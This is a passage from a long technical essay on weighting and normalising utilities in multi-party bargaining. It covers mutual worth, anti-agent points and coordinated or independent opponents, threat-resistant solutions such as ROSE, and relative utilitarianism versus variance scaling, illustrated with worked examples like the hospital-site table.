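It is also unclear who counts as a party. A commenter noted that strangers pass each other without handing over their money, although each would gain from controlling the other. Armstrong replied that the strangers belong to the same economic system and will interact in future, at least indirectly. On that view, almost everyone is a party to almost every bargain, and the weights under full control would be close to equal unless a few parties held a large share of what everyone wanted.

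Normalising each party's utility without reference to the others' utilities would not prevent the newcomer effect, because C changes the ranges of A and B through what it can do, not through what it wants. If C's preferences changed completely but its default behaviour did not, full control would still be worth 101 to A and 102 to B. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), which is mainly about combining moral theories, Armstrong called such methods individual normalisations. He wrote that mutual worth is one only if the choice of default is also individual, which would defeat the method's purpose.

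### Pairwise rates that contradict each other

Pairwise control avoids the newcomer effect, because the rate between A and B depends only on what they can do for each other while everyone else keeps to the default. However, the rates for different pairs may be inconsistent with one another.

Suppose A is a doctor, B a builder and C a farmer. A is hungry, B is ill and C's roof leaks, so A most needs C, B most needs A and C most needs B. Each values control of the person they most need at 2 and control of the other person at 1.

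| Pair | Gain to the first from controlling the second | Gain to the second from controlling the first | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | A counts double |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | B counts double |
| C and A | 1 | 2 | C counts double |

A counts twice as much as B, B twice as much as C, and C twice as much as A. No set of weights fits all three rates, because the first two imply that A counts four times as much as C. Normalising by the value of full control gives consistent weights in this example. Full control is worth 3 to each of them, so their weights are equal.

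Three parties' rates fit together if the gains multiplied in one direction around the circle equal the gains multiplied in the other:

g(A, B) × g(B, C) × g(C, A) = g(B, A) × g(C, B) × g(A, C)

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 8. The test doesn't depend on the choice of utility scales, because doubling A's utility function doubles one factor on each side. When all the gains are positive, the condition holds exactly when some set of weights makes the two members of every pair gain equally from controlling each other. If A, B and C have 2, 1 and 100 units, these weights are 2, 1 and 100. Control of C is worth 100 to A and control of A is worth 2 to C, and both become 200 after weighting.

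For larger groups, we need only check the sets of three that include one chosen party. The rates between that party and each of the others fix all the weights, and each check tests whether one of the remaining rates agrees with those weights. With n parties this takes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 checks, which is one for three parties and 36 for ten.

The condition holds when the parties agree about the relative value of one another's decisions, as they do when all they control is a resource that everyone values linearly. It can fail in less contrived cases than the circle of doctor, builder and farmer. When A gets only a hundredth of a unit of utility from each of C's units, control of B and control of C are each worth 1 to A, while control of A is worth 2 to each of them. A therefore counts twice as much as either B or C, which implies that B and C should count equally. But when B and C are compared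 directly, C counts 100 times as much as B.

Money does not remove the problem. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains how a resource that all parties value linearly lets them compare their gains. In its example, Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens that Bob can exchange for far more money than Alice can. Without payments, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions split the tokens equally, although both parties could do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. But the rates in the circle would still contradict each other even if the gains of 1 and 2 were all sums of money. Weighting everyone's money equally would make the weights consistent, but it would ignore differences in power, since A, B and C would get equal weights even when they own 2, 1 and 100 units.

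Another possible repair is to average the conflicting rates. Adding up each party's pairwise gains and dividing 1 by the total gives the same weights as full control if utilities are additively separable. A geometric average works better with ratios. It multiplies together a party's rates against all n members of the group, including a rate of 1 against itself, and takes the nth root. This gives equal weights to the doctor, builder and farmer, and it leaves the weights 2 : 1 : 100 unchanged because those rates already agree. But the geometric average brings back the newcomer effect when A has little interest in C's goods. A then counts about 9.3 times as much as B, compared with twice as much before C arrived.

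No extension of mutual worth to three parties can always give two parties Armstrong's weights when they bargain alone and also keep the ratio between them fixed when a third arrives. If a rule did both, it would have to reproduce all three pairwise rates, because any pair could have been there first. That is impossible when the product condition fails. Full control lets the newcomer change the ratio even with 2, 1 and 100 units, where the pairwise rates agree and a rule could meet both conditions.

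## The worst case when several opponents share the opposite goal

Armstrong's anti-agent point replaces the default with the utility a party can secure against an opponent with exactly the opposite goal. With more than two parties, this could mean that one anti-agent makes all the others' decisions, or that each of the others becomes a separate anti-agent.

A single anti-agent who controls everyone else has more moves, but it still plays a two-party zero-sum game, which has one value. Separate anti-agents often can't do as much damage, even though they share the same goal, because the most damaging strategy is usually random and they may have no way to randomise together.

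The utopia point doesn't have this problem, so only the low end of the scale depends on how well the others can coordinate. If everyone else shares a party's utility, at least one definite outcome is best, and once they agree on which one to aim for, each can do its part without randomising.

### A game with three possible low points

Party 1 chooses A or B, while parties 2 and 3 each choose H or T. Nobody sees anyone else's choice. Party 1 gets 1, except at (A, H, H) and (B, T, T), where it gets 0. The game is a relabelled form of three-person Matching Pennies, which *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) also uses as an example. The calculations of ranges and weights are original.

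Suppose parties 2 and 3 are anti-agents who share a coin toss that party 1 cannot see. They both play H on heads and both play T on tails. Whatever party 1 chooses, it gets 0 half the time, so it averages 1/2. It can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing its own coin to choose between A and B, because no pair of choices by the others makes both A and B give 0.

If parties 2 and 3 toss separate coins instead, they both get H only a quarter of the time and both get T a quarter of the time, so party 1 averages 3/4. Other probabilities don't help them. Suppose party 2 plays H with probability p and party 3 with probability q. Party 1 then averages 1 − pq by choosing A and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) by choosing B. If p + q is at most 1, then pq is at most 1/4, so A gives party 1 at least 3/4. If p + q is greater than 1, the same argument shows that B gives it at least 3/4.

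The outcome (B, H, H) gives party 1 its maximum utility of 1, and the opponents can lower that only by switching together. If party 2 alone switches to T, the outcome is (B, T, H), which still gives party 1 a utility of 1, and the same is true if party 3 alone switches. No party can do better by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-party zero-sum game, a party gets the same utility in every equilibrium, but here party 1 gets 3/4 in one and 1 in another.

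| Parties 2 and 3 | Low point of party 1 | Range up to utopia at 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a hidden coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Toss separate coins | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Stay at (B, H, H) | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Party 1 counts twice as much in the sum when its hypothetical enemies cannot coordinate, although its own options and preferences are the same.

The factor grows with the number of opponents. Suppose there are m opponents, and party 1 gets 1 unless it chooses A and they all choose H, or it chooses B and they all choose T, in which case it gets 0. Opponents with a shared coin can still hold party 1 to an expected 1/2. Separate coins all land on H with probability only 1/2^m, and the same is true of T, so opponents using them hold party 1 to 1 − 1/2^m. With nine opponents, replacing the shared coin with separate coins shrinks party 1's range from 1/2 to 1/512 and raises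 its weight from 2 to 512.

### How much coordination to assume

Opponents need very little to coordinate. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes team members who write several joint plans in advance, put each in an envelope and pick one envelope at random just before play. They can pick the same envelope without meeting if they all feed the time on a common clock into the same random number generator. The adversary must not know which envelope they picked. In the A/B game, party 1 would use that knowledge to avoid every 0.

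Conversely, one decision-maker may be unable to coordinate its own moves. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) mentions an agent who controls several resources that cannot communicate, as happens in security work. A single anti-agent acting through parties in separate rooms might do no better than several independent anti-agents. The worst case depends on whether the other parties can base their decisions on a random signal that the target cannot see.

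In an intermediate case, parties 2 and 3 match three quarters of the time, equally often on H and on T. Party 1 then averages 0.625, and its weight is about 2.7. Bavly and Peretz define a continuous range of low points by limiting the mutual information between the opponents' choices, which measures how much one choice reveals about the other. As the limit rises from zero to one bit, the low point in the A/B game falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

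Memory can also affect the result when the same game is played many times. If party 1 remembers every round, its opponents' next choices are independent given what it has seen, and it can still average 3/4. But if its memory is limited, opponents who randomised separately at the start may look coordinated to it. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of coordination is at most proportional to the opponents' memory divided by party 1's. Party 1 can be confident of nearly 3/4 only if it remembers far more rounds than its opponents do.

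Defining the worst case as the most that a party can guarantee itself avoids all of these complications. Against independent opponents, this amount differs from the least that they can hold the party to. In the A/B game, party 1 can guarantee only 1/2, whether or not the others can coordinate. If it always plays A, for example, they can respond with (H, H), which requires no randomness. Their lack of coordination helps party 1 only if they fix their probabilities first and party 1 then responds.

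If the anti-agent point means what a party can guarantee itself, it therefore always equals the party's value against a single, fully coordinated anti-agent. This seems to be the best extension of Armstrong's definition, because it gives one number for every party and matches the full-control version of the utopia point. However, it assumes that the other parties can use a secret signal to coordinate against that party, even if they could never do so.

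### The best that independent opponents can do

Those who prefer to assume independent opponents can use an established theory. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) studied a team of players with identical payoffs against one adversary with opposing interests. The members can discuss their strategies before play but cannot communicate or share a random signal during it. A team-maxmin profile is a list of independent strategies, one per member, that maximises the team's worst-case payoff.

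Von Stengel and Koller proved that every finite game of this kind has such a profile and that the adversary always has a reply that makes it an equilibrium. They also showed that these are exactly the equilibria with the highest payoff to the team. In the A/B game, parties 2 and 3 are the team, and their separate fair coins are the team-maxmin profile. Party 1 completes the equilibrium by also tossing a fair coin. The theorem gives a reason to choose 3/4 over 1 as the low point, because opponents who talk beforehand would not settle for (B, H, H). *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, such as games where firms choose prices or quantities.

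An equilibrium is a weaker guarantee here than with two players. When party 1 tosses its coin, neither opponent can hurt it more by changing strategy alone, but if both switch to H, they lower its average from 3/4 to 1/2. Iimura notes that the adversary's equilibrium strategy is vulnerable to such joint changes. The low point of 3/4 is stable only because the rules forbid the opponents to change strategies together.

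### Why the independent case is hard to compute

Linear programming can efficiently find the value against a single anti-agent, even in large games. No comparable method is known for several independent anti-agents. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that when three players have n options each, it is NP-hard to calculate the lowest payoff to which two of them can hold the third, even to within 3/n². An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have none today.

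The proof turns the problem of deciding whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours, so that no two linked points have the same colour, into a game. Parties 2 and 3 each name a point and a colour. Party 1 picks one of these two parties and guesses which point it named. Party 1 gets 1 if the guess is right, or if the other two contradict each other by giving the same point different colours or two linked points the same colour.

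If the network has n points and a valid colouring exists, parties 2 and 3 can memorise it. Each names a random point and its colour, so they never contradict each other, and party 1 succeeds only by guessing, with probability 1/n. If there is no valid colouring, opponents who choose independently sometimes contradict each other, and party 1 can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Calculating party 1's low point precisely enough would therefore show whether a valid colouring exists.

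If the opponents could coordinate, the puzzle would be irrelevant. They could always name the same random point and the same colour, which would hold party 1 to 1/n on any network. The puzzle is hard only because each opponent must avoid contradicting the other without knowing what the other will say.

*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* showed that the problem remains hard even when much larger errors are acceptable. It left open whether a fast method could get within a fixed error, such as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the target has only a few options, though, the paper's algorithm gives a close approximation in a reasonable time.

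When opponents act independently, the low point can also be irrational, even in a small game where every payoff is 0 or 1. In one of their examples, party 1 chooses one of three bets: that both opponents will choose H, that party 2 will choose T, or that party 3 will choose T. It gets 1 if the bet is right and 0 otherwise. Coordinated opponents hold it to 1/3 by choosing (H, H), (H, T) and (T, H) equally often. Independent opponents do best by each choosing H with a probability of about 0.618, which holds party 1 to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

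Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is not enough, because (B, H, H) is also an equilibrium of the A/B game and gives the wrong low point. Even finding an arbitrary equilibrium is thought to be hard in general. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that finding an exact one is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, for which there is no known general efficient method.

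### Letting the parties attack each other

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting as owencb on Armstrong's post, suggested a hybrid in which the two parties are each other's anti-agents in a single game. He called the result a defection point, and it serves as the default for the Nash solution.

In the barter example where Jack can destroy Bill's goods, the defection point is 0 for Bill, who loses everything, and 6 for Jack, who keeps his pen, toy, knife and hat (1 + 1 + 2 + 2). If lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution from that defection point gives Bill the pen, toy and box, plus a one-in-four chance of the knife. Bill ends up with a utility of 19.5 and Jack with 12.5, which are 7.5 and 6.5 more than they started with. Without the power to destroy, Bill gained 12 and Jack gained 5, so the threat helps Jack here too.

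The defection point may not be unique, even with two parties. Each party wants to lower the other's utility and is indifferent to its own, so the game is not zero-sum. Suppose each party chooses X or Y. Each loses 1 if both choose X, 2 if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. When their choices match, neither can do more damage by switching alone, so the default could be a loss of 1 each or a loss of 2 each.

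Having three parties creates a more basic problem, because party 1 now has to decide whom to hurt. The obvious extension is to have it minimise the sum of the others' utilities. If it can reduce either party 2's utility by three units or party 3's by two, it attacks party 2. But doubling party 3's utility function raises its potential loss to four units, so party 1 now attacks party 3. The default therefore depends on how the utilities are scaled, which the procedure was supposed to settle. Using this default would also remove the Nash solution's advantage of not needing a common scale.

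An alternative default is the list of anti-agent points. Each point comes from a game that involves only one party's utility, so no utilities have to be summed. Any equilibrium of the original game gives every party at least its anti-agent point, so a feasible outcome that does this always exists. However, the same weapon can count more than once in the list. If party 1 has one missile, the missile lowers the points of both party 2 and party 3, although it can hit only one of them.

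### How the power to harm changes the weights

Armstrong conceded that the method is vulnerable to threats. The power to harm a party widens that party's range of utilities, which lowers its weight. With three parties, this may help the third party rather than the one that could do the harm.

Suppose three parties each have a range of 1, and party 2 then acquires a way to lower party 1's utility by a further 4 units. An anti-agent in party 2's place would use it, so party 1's range increases to 5 and its weight falls from 1 to 1/5. The other two weights stay at 1. Now consider a good worth 0.5 to party 1 and 0.2 to party 3. Before the change, giving it to party 1 produced the higher sum. Afterwards, giving it to party 1 adds only 0.1 to the sum, while giving it to party 3 adds 0.2, so party 3 gets it without having threatened anyone, and party 2 gains nothing.

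Party 2 can even lose by being dangerous. Suppose the group must choose between two projects:

| Project | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Parties 1 and 2 both want the bridge, and together they originally outweigh party 3. Once party 2 can harm party 1, party 1's preference counts for only a fifth as much, and the group builds the tunnel. Party 2 is worse off because its power to harm party 1 reduced its ally's weight. This can't happen with only two parties, because lowering one party's weight never makes the option with the highest sum worse for the other.

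In other cases, a third party makes a threat more valuable. If party 2 can lower the utility of either of the others by 4 units, but not both, each one's low point is still calculated as if it were the target. Both of their weights fall to 1/5, so party 2 counts five times as much as either. If all three can lower the utility of each of the others by 4 units, every range becomes 9, so the weights are equal and the threats cancel out.

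These effects make the scale a questionable guide for an arbitrator. It rewards parties for acquiring weapons they would never use, and with three parties the reward may go to a bystander. One could reply that actual negotiations also favour the strong, and Armstrong wanted a solution that takes account of power. But a negotiator who can hurt one party would normally expect something in return for holding back, and maximising the sum does not guarantee this.

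### Fallbacks that do not reward threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looked for a way to remove the reward for threats. Diffractor started from the CoCo value, a solution for parties who can pay each other. With two parties, each chooses a fallback strategy that maximises its own money minus the other's. They then agree to whatever produces the most money in total and split the improvement over the fallback equally. If one party can cost the other $1,000 at no cost to itself, the fallback is $0 for the first party and −$1,000 for the second. Calling off the attack saves $1,000, and the party that threatened it gets $500 of that.

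Diffractor objected that the attacker chooses such a fallback only because it expects the other side to give in, and would have no reason to carry it out if negotiations really failed. The suggested replacement is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each party and nobody can gain by ignoring the recommendation. If attacking leaves the attacker even slightly worse off, no correlated equilibrium includes the attack, so the threat gains the attacker nothing. If attacking makes no difference to the attacker's payoff, some correlated equilibria include the attack and others don't.

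Diffractor acknowledged two difficulties, one of which is that a game usually has many correlated equilibria and the proposal does not say which to use. A commenter objected that a party that can choose its policy before bargaining begins may do better by sincerely committing to the attack, which would make the threat credible after all. The commenter added that parties could also gain by changing their preferences in advance to produce a more favourable equilibrium.

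The other difficulty appears only with more than two parties. How the proposal divides the gains depends on what each group could get without the rest. Diffractor could not decide whether to treat the rest as one large player or as an uncoordinated horde. This is much like the choice between coordinated and independent anti-agents, except that the outsiders are pursuing their own interests.

Diffractor later developed the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), which also assumes that the parties can pay each other. With two parties, one moves first and offers the other just enough money to choose the reply with the highest total utility. Suppose that after party 1's move, party 2 can choose between a selfish reply, worth 0 to party 1 and 6 to party 2, and a cooperative reply, worth 9 and 1. Party 1 pays 5 for the cooperative reply and keeps 4. If party 1 also destroys 3 units of party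 2's utility, the two replies are worth 3 and −2 to party 2. The difference is still 5, so party 1 pays the same price and gains nothing from the destruction.

The second mover can then offer the first mover the same amount in return for a plan that produces the highest total, and keep the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each party moves first.

The first of two attempts to extend this to more than two parties treated each group as a single player and averaged each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join. This sometimes gave a party less than it could guarantee by itself, which cannot happen with two parties. In Diffractor's example, the residents of a house negotiate with a bomb that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The rule gives the bomb only slightly more than −1, so it refuses the deal and gets 0 by exploding.

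The final definition instead puts the individual parties in a random order, and each claims the amount it adds to what the parties before it could extract. Diffractor proved that this gives every party at least what it can guarantee alone, for any number of parties. The result also stays the same if each party gets a button that destroys any other party's utility.

The protection covers only unconditional harm. In the example with two replies, suppose party 1 can commit to destroying 5 units of party 2's utility only if party 2 replies selfishly. Both replies are now worth 1 to party 2, so party 1 no longer has to give up any utility to get cooperation and keeps all 9. Diffractor accepted that such conditional threats still work, but argued that the attacker's gain depends on how much it can get from compliance, not on how much damage it could do.

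Neither proposal supplies a low point for Armstrong's scale. Both start from amounts of money, which already put the parties' gains in a common unit. Without payments, even two parties may have several ROSE outcomes, and Diffractor had not proved that at least one always exists. One could still use the underlying idea to measure each party's range from what it would get against opponents who pursue their own interests. But such games often have many equilibria, whereas the two-party zero-sum game has a single value, which is why Armstrong turned to anti-agents.

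## Scales based on random choices and averages

Mutual worth and the anti-agent point both require a judgement about what the other parties could do for or to each party. Some other scales need only a list of possible outcomes and each party's utility for each one. They need no default point, and their definitions are the same for any number of parties.

For each party, let max, min and mean be its highest, lowest and average utility over the list. Let s be the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

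| Scale | Normalised utility |
|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | (u − min)/(max − min) |
| Mean to maximum | (u − mean)/(max − mean) |
| Variance | (u − mean)/s |

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong wrote that the mean-to-maximum scale appealed to him most. The mean is the expected result of a random choice, and he saw an agent's task as moving the outcome from that result to the best one.

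### One list of options, three answers

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, must choose one of five sites for a shared hospital. The example and its calculations are original. The sums measure each town's utility with its worst site set to zero, which doesn't affect the ranking. They are comparable only within a column.

| Site | A | B | C | Sum, minimum to maximum | Sum, mean to maximum | Sum, variance |
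|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1.80 | **5.12** | 4.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | **2.00** | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1.90 | 3.55 | **5.15** |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 3.57 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.50 | 4.57 | 4.10 |

Every town's utility runs from 0 to 10, so the minimum-to-maximum scale gives the towns equal weights and selects site 2. The gap between average and maximum utility is 5 for A, 5.8 for B and 2.8 for C, whose average is 7.2. The mean-to-maximum scale therefore gives C roughly twice the weight of either other town and selects site 1. The standard deviations are 3.2 for A, 4.4 for B and 3.9 for C. A's is the smallest because three of its utilities are close to its average, so the variance scale gives A the most weight and selects site 3.

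A fourth town that only has preferences about these five sites would not change the other towns' weights, because each town's weight depends on its own column of utilities alone. If the fourth town also offered a sixth site, the weights could change, as Sue's boat changed the weights of Bill and Jack.

None of the three scales depends on who owns the land or who could block the project. In the earlier example of parties with 2, 1 and 100 units, each could at best have all 103 units and at worst none, so the minimum-to-maximum scale would weight them equally. However, the power to harm a party can still lower its weight, as with the anti-agent point. Armstrong saw no clear reason why the worst outcome should matter and suspected that using it invited extortion.

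### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Economists use the name "relative utilitarianism" for the rule that scales each party's utilities from minimum to maximum and then adds them. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences obey the usual axioms for choices between lotteries and respect unanimous preferences. His theorem does not determine the weights.

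Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of those axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, prevents a group from considering how strongly its members prefer one option to another. Their main change was to remove this restriction, and they showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms.

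*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from David Pearce to illustrate why the restriction is too strong. Four of five children prefer x to y, because they get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Comparing a toy with a life requires information about other outcomes, such as those in which one of the first four children dies.

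No rule satisfies all five of the following axioms. The three starting axioms require that the group's preferences be rational, respect unanimity and treat all parties alike. The other two limit what information the group can use. The ranking of the available options must not depend on preferences about unavailable ones, and removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest.

Peitler and Schlag weaken each of the last two axioms in turn to cover only comparable options. An option is comparable to a set of others if every party is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. Adding such an option to the set can change the mean or standard deviation of a party's utilities but cannot change their minimum or maximum, so the result is a scale from minimum to maximum rather than one of the other two.

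Weakening the axiom about removed options gives relative utilitarianism with utilities scaled over the available options, while weakening the axiom about unavailable options gives the rule of Dhillon and Mertens, which scales utilities over all conceivable options. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n parties.

The two versions give different results for the children. If x and y are the only available options, each child's scale runs from one to the other, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, a toy is a negligible part of each child's range, and y wins.

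Scaling over the available options can also produce cycles. With two options, scaling by minimum to maximum, mean to maximum or variance gives each party an equal vote, unless that party is indifferent. Suppose party 1 ranks R over Q over P, party 2 ranks P over R over Q, and party 3 ranks Q over P over R. Then Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R, each by two votes to one. Two parties with equal votes can't create such a cycle, because they either agree or tie. The three-party example adapts one from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020), which recommends scaling across all the decisions that could arise.

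### An arbitrator's reasons to add

Dhillon and Mertens rank outcomes without reference to a default. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) adapts their rule to bargaining. The scale runs from each party's default utility to its ideal utility, and the solution must leave nobody below the default. Peitler later used the same scale.

Pivato imagines an arbitrator who ranks bargaining solutions and accepts three axioms. The arbitrator prefers one solution to another if it is never worse for any party and sometimes better for one. The arbitrator evaluates lotteries between solutions consistently. The arbitrator is also indifferent between dictatorships, in which one party gets its ideal utility and everyone else stays at the default. Relative utilitarianism is the only solution that no other beats under any ranking that satisfies the axioms. If the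 arbitrator can compare every pair of solutions, relative utilitarianism is at least as good as all the others.

A calculation with three parties shows why only the sum matters to such an arbitrator. The outcomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) both have a sum of 1.8. A coin toss between the even outcome and a dictator chosen with equal odds gives each party an expected utility of about 0.47. So does a coin toss between the uneven outcome and a dictator chosen with probabilities of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The arbitrator doesn't care who the dictator is and must therefore regard the two original outcomes as equally good.

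Pivato doubts that the parties would accept the axiom about dictatorships, because even supporters of democracy tend to object less to their own dictatorship than to anyone else's. He therefore offers the theorem as advice to a neutral arbitrator. A powerful party could also object that the axiom assumes everyone's ideal gain counts equally, which is the point that party disputes.

His other argument is that a self-interested person who expects a long series of unknown bargaining problems, and is equally likely to have each role in them, would prefer relative utilitarianism to any other scale-invariant solution. Armstrong's defence of mutual worth was similar, but a commenter objected that it added utilities in different units. Pivato avoids this problem by assuming that how much each party has at stake is independent of the rest of the problem and is the same on average for every role. The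 assumption fails if, for instance, employers regularly have less at stake than workers.

### Options that nobody would choose

The usual objection to relative utilitarianism is that irrelevant options can change its choice. Sites 4 and 5 are no better than site 1 for C and worse for both A and B, so no town has a reason to argue for them. But if the towns delete them from the list, A's utility runs from 4 to 10 and B's from 2 to 10, while C's still runs from 0 to 10. The narrower ranges give A and B more weight, and the choice moves from site 2 to site 3. Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) notes.

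Gonczarowski and Segev instead measure each party's range over only the Pareto optimal outcomes. They derive this scale from six axioms for measuring how far an outcome falls short of the best one. In the hospital example, the sums are 1.33 for site 1, 1.60 for site 2 and 1.88 for site 3, whether or not sites 4 and 5 are on the list. Choosing site 2 instead of site 3 would lower the towns' utilities by an average of about 9 per cent of their ranges.

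Their scale offers less protection against the effects of newcomers. Suppose a fourth town joins and likes only site 4. Site 4 is now Pareto optimal, so the lowest utilities of A and B fall back to 0, and the three original towns' total is again higher at site 2 than at site 3. Any scale that ignores dominated options makes the towns' weights depend on who else is in the group, because whether an option is dominated depends on everyone's preferences.

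### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to scaling from minimum to maximum for a different reason. Their parties are mainly moral theories, each weighted by the probability that a decision-maker assigns to it. In their example, Sophie gives a probability of 1 per cent to a theory that forbids all lies and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Scaling from minimum to maximum treats the lie as being as bad for the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are for utilitarianism, so Sophie must tell the truth.

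The same can happen among people. A party that divides all outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable has its whole range at stake in many decisions, while a party whose range includes a rare catastrophe and a rare triumph has almost none of its range at stake in most of them.

Mean-to-maximum scaling gives unequal weights to parties with mirror-image preferences. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One party assigns a utility of 1 to nine of them and 0 to the tenth, while another assigns 0 to the nine and 1 to the tenth. The gap between mean and maximum is 0.1 for the first party and 0.9 for the second, so the first gets nine times as much weight. Minimum-to-maximum scaling and variance scaling both give the two parties equal weights.

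Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want a scale that gives every party an equal say, and propose two ways to make this precise. The first treats a party's utilities for m options as the coordinates of a point in m dimensions. A party that is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, and its point lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. A party's distance from this line can therefore measure its say. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the party's utilities, so equal distances mean equal variances.

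The result depends on the definition of distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports normalising by the range from minimum to maximum. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

Their other argument is about how much a party would gain from slightly more weight. A small increase can switch the choice from option Q to option P only if the two are almost tied. The chance of this is proportional to the party's utility difference between P and Q, because a larger difference can overcome a larger deficit. If the choice switches, the party gains that difference. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average of these squares over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance. Scaling by variance makes the expected gain equal for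 every party, if nothing is known in advance about which options the others will favour.

If equal say means only an equal chance of changing the result, regardless of the benefit, the argument supports a scale based on the average absolute difference between options. Variance is the only scale that both arguments can support, and its defenders think the most natural versions of the two arguments are the ones that support it.

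The main objection to the variance scale is that it depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the towns list site 4 twice, because the hospital there could face north or south and nobody cares which. The standard deviations become 3.48, 4.31 and 3.73, and the variance scale now selects site 2 instead of site 3. The minimum-to-maximum scale is unaffected, because a duplicate doesn't change any town's best or worst option.

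Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight options by how likely they are to be available instead of counting them. Parties to a bargain may disagree about those probabilities, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that adding up different people's preferences requires shared probabilities anyway. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives from axioms a rule that averages the parties' beliefs to get shared probabilities and then adds their utilities, scaled to the same range.

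Armstrong, who had worked on these scales with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, raised a related problem that probabilities do not solve. Suppose the group's next decision is equally likely to come in summer, when only A cares about it, or in winter, when only B does. The party that cares gets 1 or 0, depending on the choice. A plan specifies a choice for each season, and its expected utility is 0 or 1/2 for each party, so A and B have equal weights.

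Suppose that in summer the parties will also see whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue. Plans can then make the summer choice depend on the colour, so A's expected utilities become 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.18, so A counts 1.41 times as much as B because of a colour that matters to nobody. The other two scales do not change. Armstrong considered this a big worry, and noted that the crudest scale, minimum to maximum, had the best formal properties.

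### Letting a random party decide

A random choice from a list depends on how the list is drawn up and may select something that nobody wants. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong therefore replaced the random option with a random dictator, a lottery that gives each party an equal chance of choosing its favourite outcome. If r is a party's expected utility from this lottery, its normalised utility is (u − r)/(max − r).

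Listing an outcome twice doesn't affect r, and neither does adding an outcome that nobody would choose. But unlike the previous three scales, this one depends on the other parties' preferences, so a new party with a different favourite outcome can change everyone's weight.

A commenter raised the usual objection to random dictators, that they never choose an outcome that is everyone's second choice. Here, however, the lottery only sets the scale, and the parties then choose the outcome with the highest sum. Armstrong replied with an example in which each of n parties has a favourite worth 1 to itself and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 1/2 to all of them. Every party expects 1/n from the lottery, so the gap between its favourite and that expectation is always 1 − 1/n, and the weights are equal. Leaving out this common factor, each favourite has a sum of 1 and the compromise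 has a sum of n/2, so they tie with two parties and the compromise wins with three or more.

This result depends little on the random dictator scale. The parties' preferences are symmetrical, so all the scales in the hospital table would also give equal weights and select the compromise. More generally, a compromise worth c to each party is selected if c is greater than 1/n, which is also the condition for every party to prefer it to the lottery. With ten parties, a compromise worth 0.11 to each is enough.

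Another commenter noticed that parties might name an outcome other than their favourite to reduce the others' weights. In the hospital example, C can do this without naming a site it likes less, because sites 1, 4 and 5 are its joint favourites. A's favourite is site 3 and B's is site 2. If C names site 1, the gaps between the lottery and the maximum are 3.3 for A, 3.0 for B and 4.7 for C, and the group selects site 3, the worst for C. If C names site 4, which is useless to A and B, the lottery becomes worse for them. Their gaps grow to 5.3 and 3.7, so their weights fall, and the group selects site 2, which raises C's utility from 0 to 6.

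### Nine parties against one

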